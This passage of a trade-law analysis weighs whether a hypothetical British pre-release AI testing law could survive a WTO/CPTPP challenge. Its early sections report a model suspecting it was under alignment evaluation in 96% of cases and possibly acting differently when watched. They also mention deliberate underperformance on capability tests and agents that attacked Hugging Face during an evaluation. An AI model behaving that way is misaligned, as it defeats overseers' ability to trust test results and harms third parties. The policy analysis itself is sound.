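Britain must also show that testing helps. Where results will take time, the Appellate Body allows governments to rely on tested reasoning, as Brazil did with tyres. But Britain's institute has published findings that Japan could use against it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently with real users.

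Given the 96% figure, good results are weaker evidence than if the model had suspected nothing, but the figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of the tests. The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

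The problem affects some tests more than others. The institute can test whether a model can help with a biological weapon by asking it technical questions and checking the answers. A model could deliberately answer badly, but testers can make this less likely by training it further on similar tasks. Tests of safeguards depend even less on the model's honesty, because human experts try to get past its refusals and can see at once whether they have succeeded. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

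That result would help Britain a great deal if it could also show that developers then fixed the faults before release. Britain should present this record separately for each danger, because a panel might accept that testing makes a material contribution to preventing biological misuse but doubt that it does so for loss of control. Britain could then keep the misuse tests and make the loss-of-control tests advisory until the methods improve.

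A release test also misses dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside a developer's evaluation, and a rule about release does not stop a developer from using a model internally. The parliamentary committee treated the lack of controls on internal use and containment as a separate gap from the lack of safety evidence before release. The Hugging Face incident is therefore stronger evidence for Britain's account of the danger than for the remedy it chose.

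Another weakness is that a British law stops a release only in Britain. A criminal abroad could use the same model to attack a British hospital, and a pathogen released elsewhere could still reach the country. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar doubt from the business secretary. Britain could answer that developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a fix made for the British test would also protect people in other countries. It would need examples from its voluntary tests to support this convincingly. If developers skipped the British market, the law would restrict trade heavily and do little for safety.

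### The trouble with 10²⁶ operations

Lawmakers like computation thresholds because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training ends, whereas nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. The American state laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The hypothetical British law would therefore have let Anthropic, a leading developer, release most of its 2026 models without a test.

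This would weaken the defence in two ways. The law would contribute less to safety, because it would miss some of the most capable models. It could also look arbitrary under the chapeau. If the Japanese developer needed more computation than Anthropic to build a weaker model, only the weaker model would have to wait for a test, and Britain could hardly justify that difference on safety grounds.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones, and developers would probably keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. A better design would use computation only as a first filter. The AI Act takes a similar approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold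 because of their capabilities.

Japan could propose a version of this design as a less restrictive alternative. Developers would run a short standard test on every model above a low threshold, and only models with worrying results would go to the institute for the full test. Britain could object that more companies would have to do some testing. But the full test causes most of the delay, and the alternative would direct it at the models most likely to be dangerous. Japan would probably win this point unless Britain had evidence that developers could not run the short test reliably.

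Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic used. A regulator would therefore need figures from the developers and a way to check them. Otherwise it might delay one company's model because of a mistaken estimate while a competitor's model went on sale.

### What Japan could propose instead

A country challenging the rules would probably first propose voluntary testing as an alternative, because the institute already does it. Britain could reply with the parliamentary committee's point that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of another committee asked the government after the Hugging Face incident whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. That question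 alone is weak evidence, and Britain would have a stronger argument if it documented cases in which a developer refused access, gave the institute too little time or released a model despite its objections.

If the government later decided to require safety testing and approval before release, Japan would cite Reynolds's statements as evidence that a British minister had thought such a law unwise. But Britain may raise its level of protection at any time, and Reynolds's objection was mostly about losing access to foreign models, not about whether voluntary tests worked. The government could largely answer Japan's argument with a short official record of what had changed since December 2026.

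Recognising foreign tests is a more serious alternative. If Japan's AI safety institute had already run equivalent tests on the model, repeating them in Britain would add delay but little safety. Such cooperation is practical, since the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, according to the reference list of *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

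Britain might have good reasons to repeat certain tests. Some questions about biological weapons draw on secret information that its institute cannot share, and a small change to a model's safeguards can make an old result useless. These reasons justify specific extra tests, but they don't justify refusing to read the Japanese results. A law that accepted foreign results by default, and let the institute repeat any test for a stated reason, would be much easier to defend.

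The GATS also requires a government that recognizes one country's certificates to give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs are equivalent. If Britain and the United States made a recognition arrangement and ignored the Japanese institute, they would be open to the complaint that defeated Argentina's list of cooperative countries, namely that the government did not follow its own criteria.

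An earlier proposal, made by Trager and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), would have made much more trade depend on recognition. An international body would certify countries, not individual companies, for their oversight of AI. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. This pressure might persuade a reluctant government to regulate, which a purely British test cannot do.

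The import ban would be hard to defend under WTO law. It would block a chair from an uncertified country because the factory had used an AI system to plan deliveries, even if the system was harmless. Participating governments would have to show why they needed to restrict so many safe products. Under the rulings in the dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, they would also have to negotiate seriously with all affected countries and accept different but comparably effective oversight. A narrower ban on only untested frontier models would be more closely connected to the danger.

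Japan could also suggest that developers report problems after release. This has some merit for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could begin with a few thousand users, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Britain would have to explain why a staged release would not protect people as well as approval before release, perhaps because one user could obtain instructions for a weapon on the first day. Reporting offers much less protection for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

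Liability would be Japan's weakest alternative. The prospect of damages gives developers a reason to be careful, but a court can award them only after people have been harmed, and few companies could pay the damages for a pandemic. Britain could also answer that it already has liability rules, as Australia answered that it already taxed tobacco. The committee treats liability as one of several measures that need to work together.

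Britain might find a testing deadline the hardest alternative to reject. Japan could propose that a model go on sale automatically if the institute had not finished testing it within 45 days, unless the institute had identified a specific danger. Business Quarter reports that the institute receives £80 million a year, while global spending on AI exceeds £2 trillion. Britain could therefore truthfully say that it has too few testers, but South Korea's similar argument about beef inspectors failed. Britain would have to show why it could not hire more people, charge developers a fee or test the riskiest models first.

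### Exemptions that could defeat the defence

Even a necessary test must not favour British companies without a good reason. The clearest mistake would be to exempt a model because a British start-up trained it or the government paid for it, since neither fact makes the model safer.

AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security systems, as the EU AI Act does, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Britain could defend such an exemption from pre-release testing if the armed forces tested these models themselves and did not release them to the public. That argument would fail if a company could avoid the test by selling a model to a ministry before releasing it to the public.

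Open-weight developers often ask for lighter rules because they publish their models and let others study them. That might justify fewer disclosure duties, but it is a poor reason to skip a test meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, since published weights cannot be recalled. Japan would raise this objection if British companies published their weights and Japanese companies did not.

Stricter treatment of open-weight models would be easier to connect to safety, even if it affected some countries more than others. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models. China is not a party to the CPTPP but could complain at the WTO. To defend the stricter test there, Britain would need to apply it to American and British open-weight models too, and avoid public statements suggesting that China was the real target.

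The institute's daily decisions matter too. It might test American models faster simply because it already works closely with their developers. Britain should record when each application arrived, how long each stage took and why any model was tested out of turn.

### The security exception as a fallback

If the general exceptions failed, Britain could invoke the CPTPP's security exception, which covers security measures "that it considers necessary". WTO panels have interpreted the same words in several disputes, and none has accepted that they exempt a government from all review.

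In the 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, the panel decided for itself that the conflict between the two countries was an emergency in international relations. Russia could then judge which measures were necessary, but it had to act in good faith. It had to identify the security interest it was protecting, and its measures had to have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia met these conditions and won.

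A 2020 panel ruling shows that a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar and prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its copyright. The panel accepted that this restriction was connected to ending contact with Qatar. It rejected the same justification for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes, because prosecuting the company would not have required contact with Qataris.

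In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The panels found that neither situation was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed, so the rulings never became binding.

These cases would make it hard for Britain to use the exception if the United States brought a GATS complaint. A general worry about future AI models is not a war or an international emergency, although a wave of AI-assisted attacks by a hostile government might be. The United States has insisted for years that nobody could review its own decisions, so it would also have to explain why a panel could review Britain's.

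The CPTPP exception has no list of circumstances, so Britain would have a better chance against Japan. If the panel followed the WTO approach to good faith, Britain would still have to name a real security interest and show a plausible connection between that interest and the tests. Preventing biological attacks and protecting critical networks from hostile states should qualify. The defence would be much less credible if the law exempted British models with the same abilities, or if ministers had praised the law as a way to help British developers.

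Britain could also use the exception's provision on withholding information to keep its biological test questions secret, but a panel applying the general exceptions would then have less evidence that the tests worked. Britain might have to give the panel a summary, or let security-cleared experts describe the tests without revealing the questions.

### If the rule were a ban, a licence or a notification duty

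A ban on releasing any model above the threshold would be much harder to defend than the testing law. The ban would probably count as a quota of zero, and Japan could propose testing as the less restrictive alternative. Britain would then have to prove that no available test could distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The argument that models recognize tests would help Britain instead of Japan, but the AI Security Institute's record of finding and measuring dangerous abilities would count against a total ban.

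The bans in the EU's AI Act differ because they target particular uses. Soprana examined the bans on systems that manipulate vulnerable groups and on social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour in ways that can lead to unfair treatment. Fang also examined the Act's bans under the GATS in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, a study in Chinese. If the EU has promised market access for the services concerned, the bans may break that promise, as the American gambling laws did.

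The EU would still have a fairly good defence. It could argue that social scoring violates public morals and that a licensing system would allow some of the conduct it considers wrong. Its defence would be weaker where it allowed a similar practice in another setting, and it would need to connect each exemption to the reason for the ban. A ban on a frontier model, by contrast, would block much harmless trade to prevent a few dangerous uses, because the release itself is not the harm and most people would use the model for ordinary work.

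The hypothetical law already requires a kind of licence, but a narrow one, because the institute can refuse permission only under published limits. If a minister could refuse a licence "in the public interest", Japan would have more room to argue that Britain was protecting local companies. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a deadline would make the licence less restrictive without weakening the safety test. Britain could also let a developer release a limited version while the institute examined the abilities that worried it.

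A notification duty would be the easiest to defend. The developer would tell the institute 30 days before release and hand over its own test results, but would not need permission to release the model. If the duty applied equally to everyone and did not require developers to disclose source code, it would probably break no CPTPP commitment. Britain could pair it with a power to ask a court to stop a dangerous release, as Anthropic's draft bill proposes for the United States.

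Japan would almost certainly propose that combination as an alternative to the testing law. Britain's best answer would be that 30 days is too short to find a hidden danger, and that a judge cannot block a release based on tests nobody has run. It could support this with figures on how long the institute's past tests took and how often they found problems that developers had missed. Without such figures, Britain would probably have to accept notification, and the institute could demand a full test whenever the developer's results gave it a specific reason for concern.
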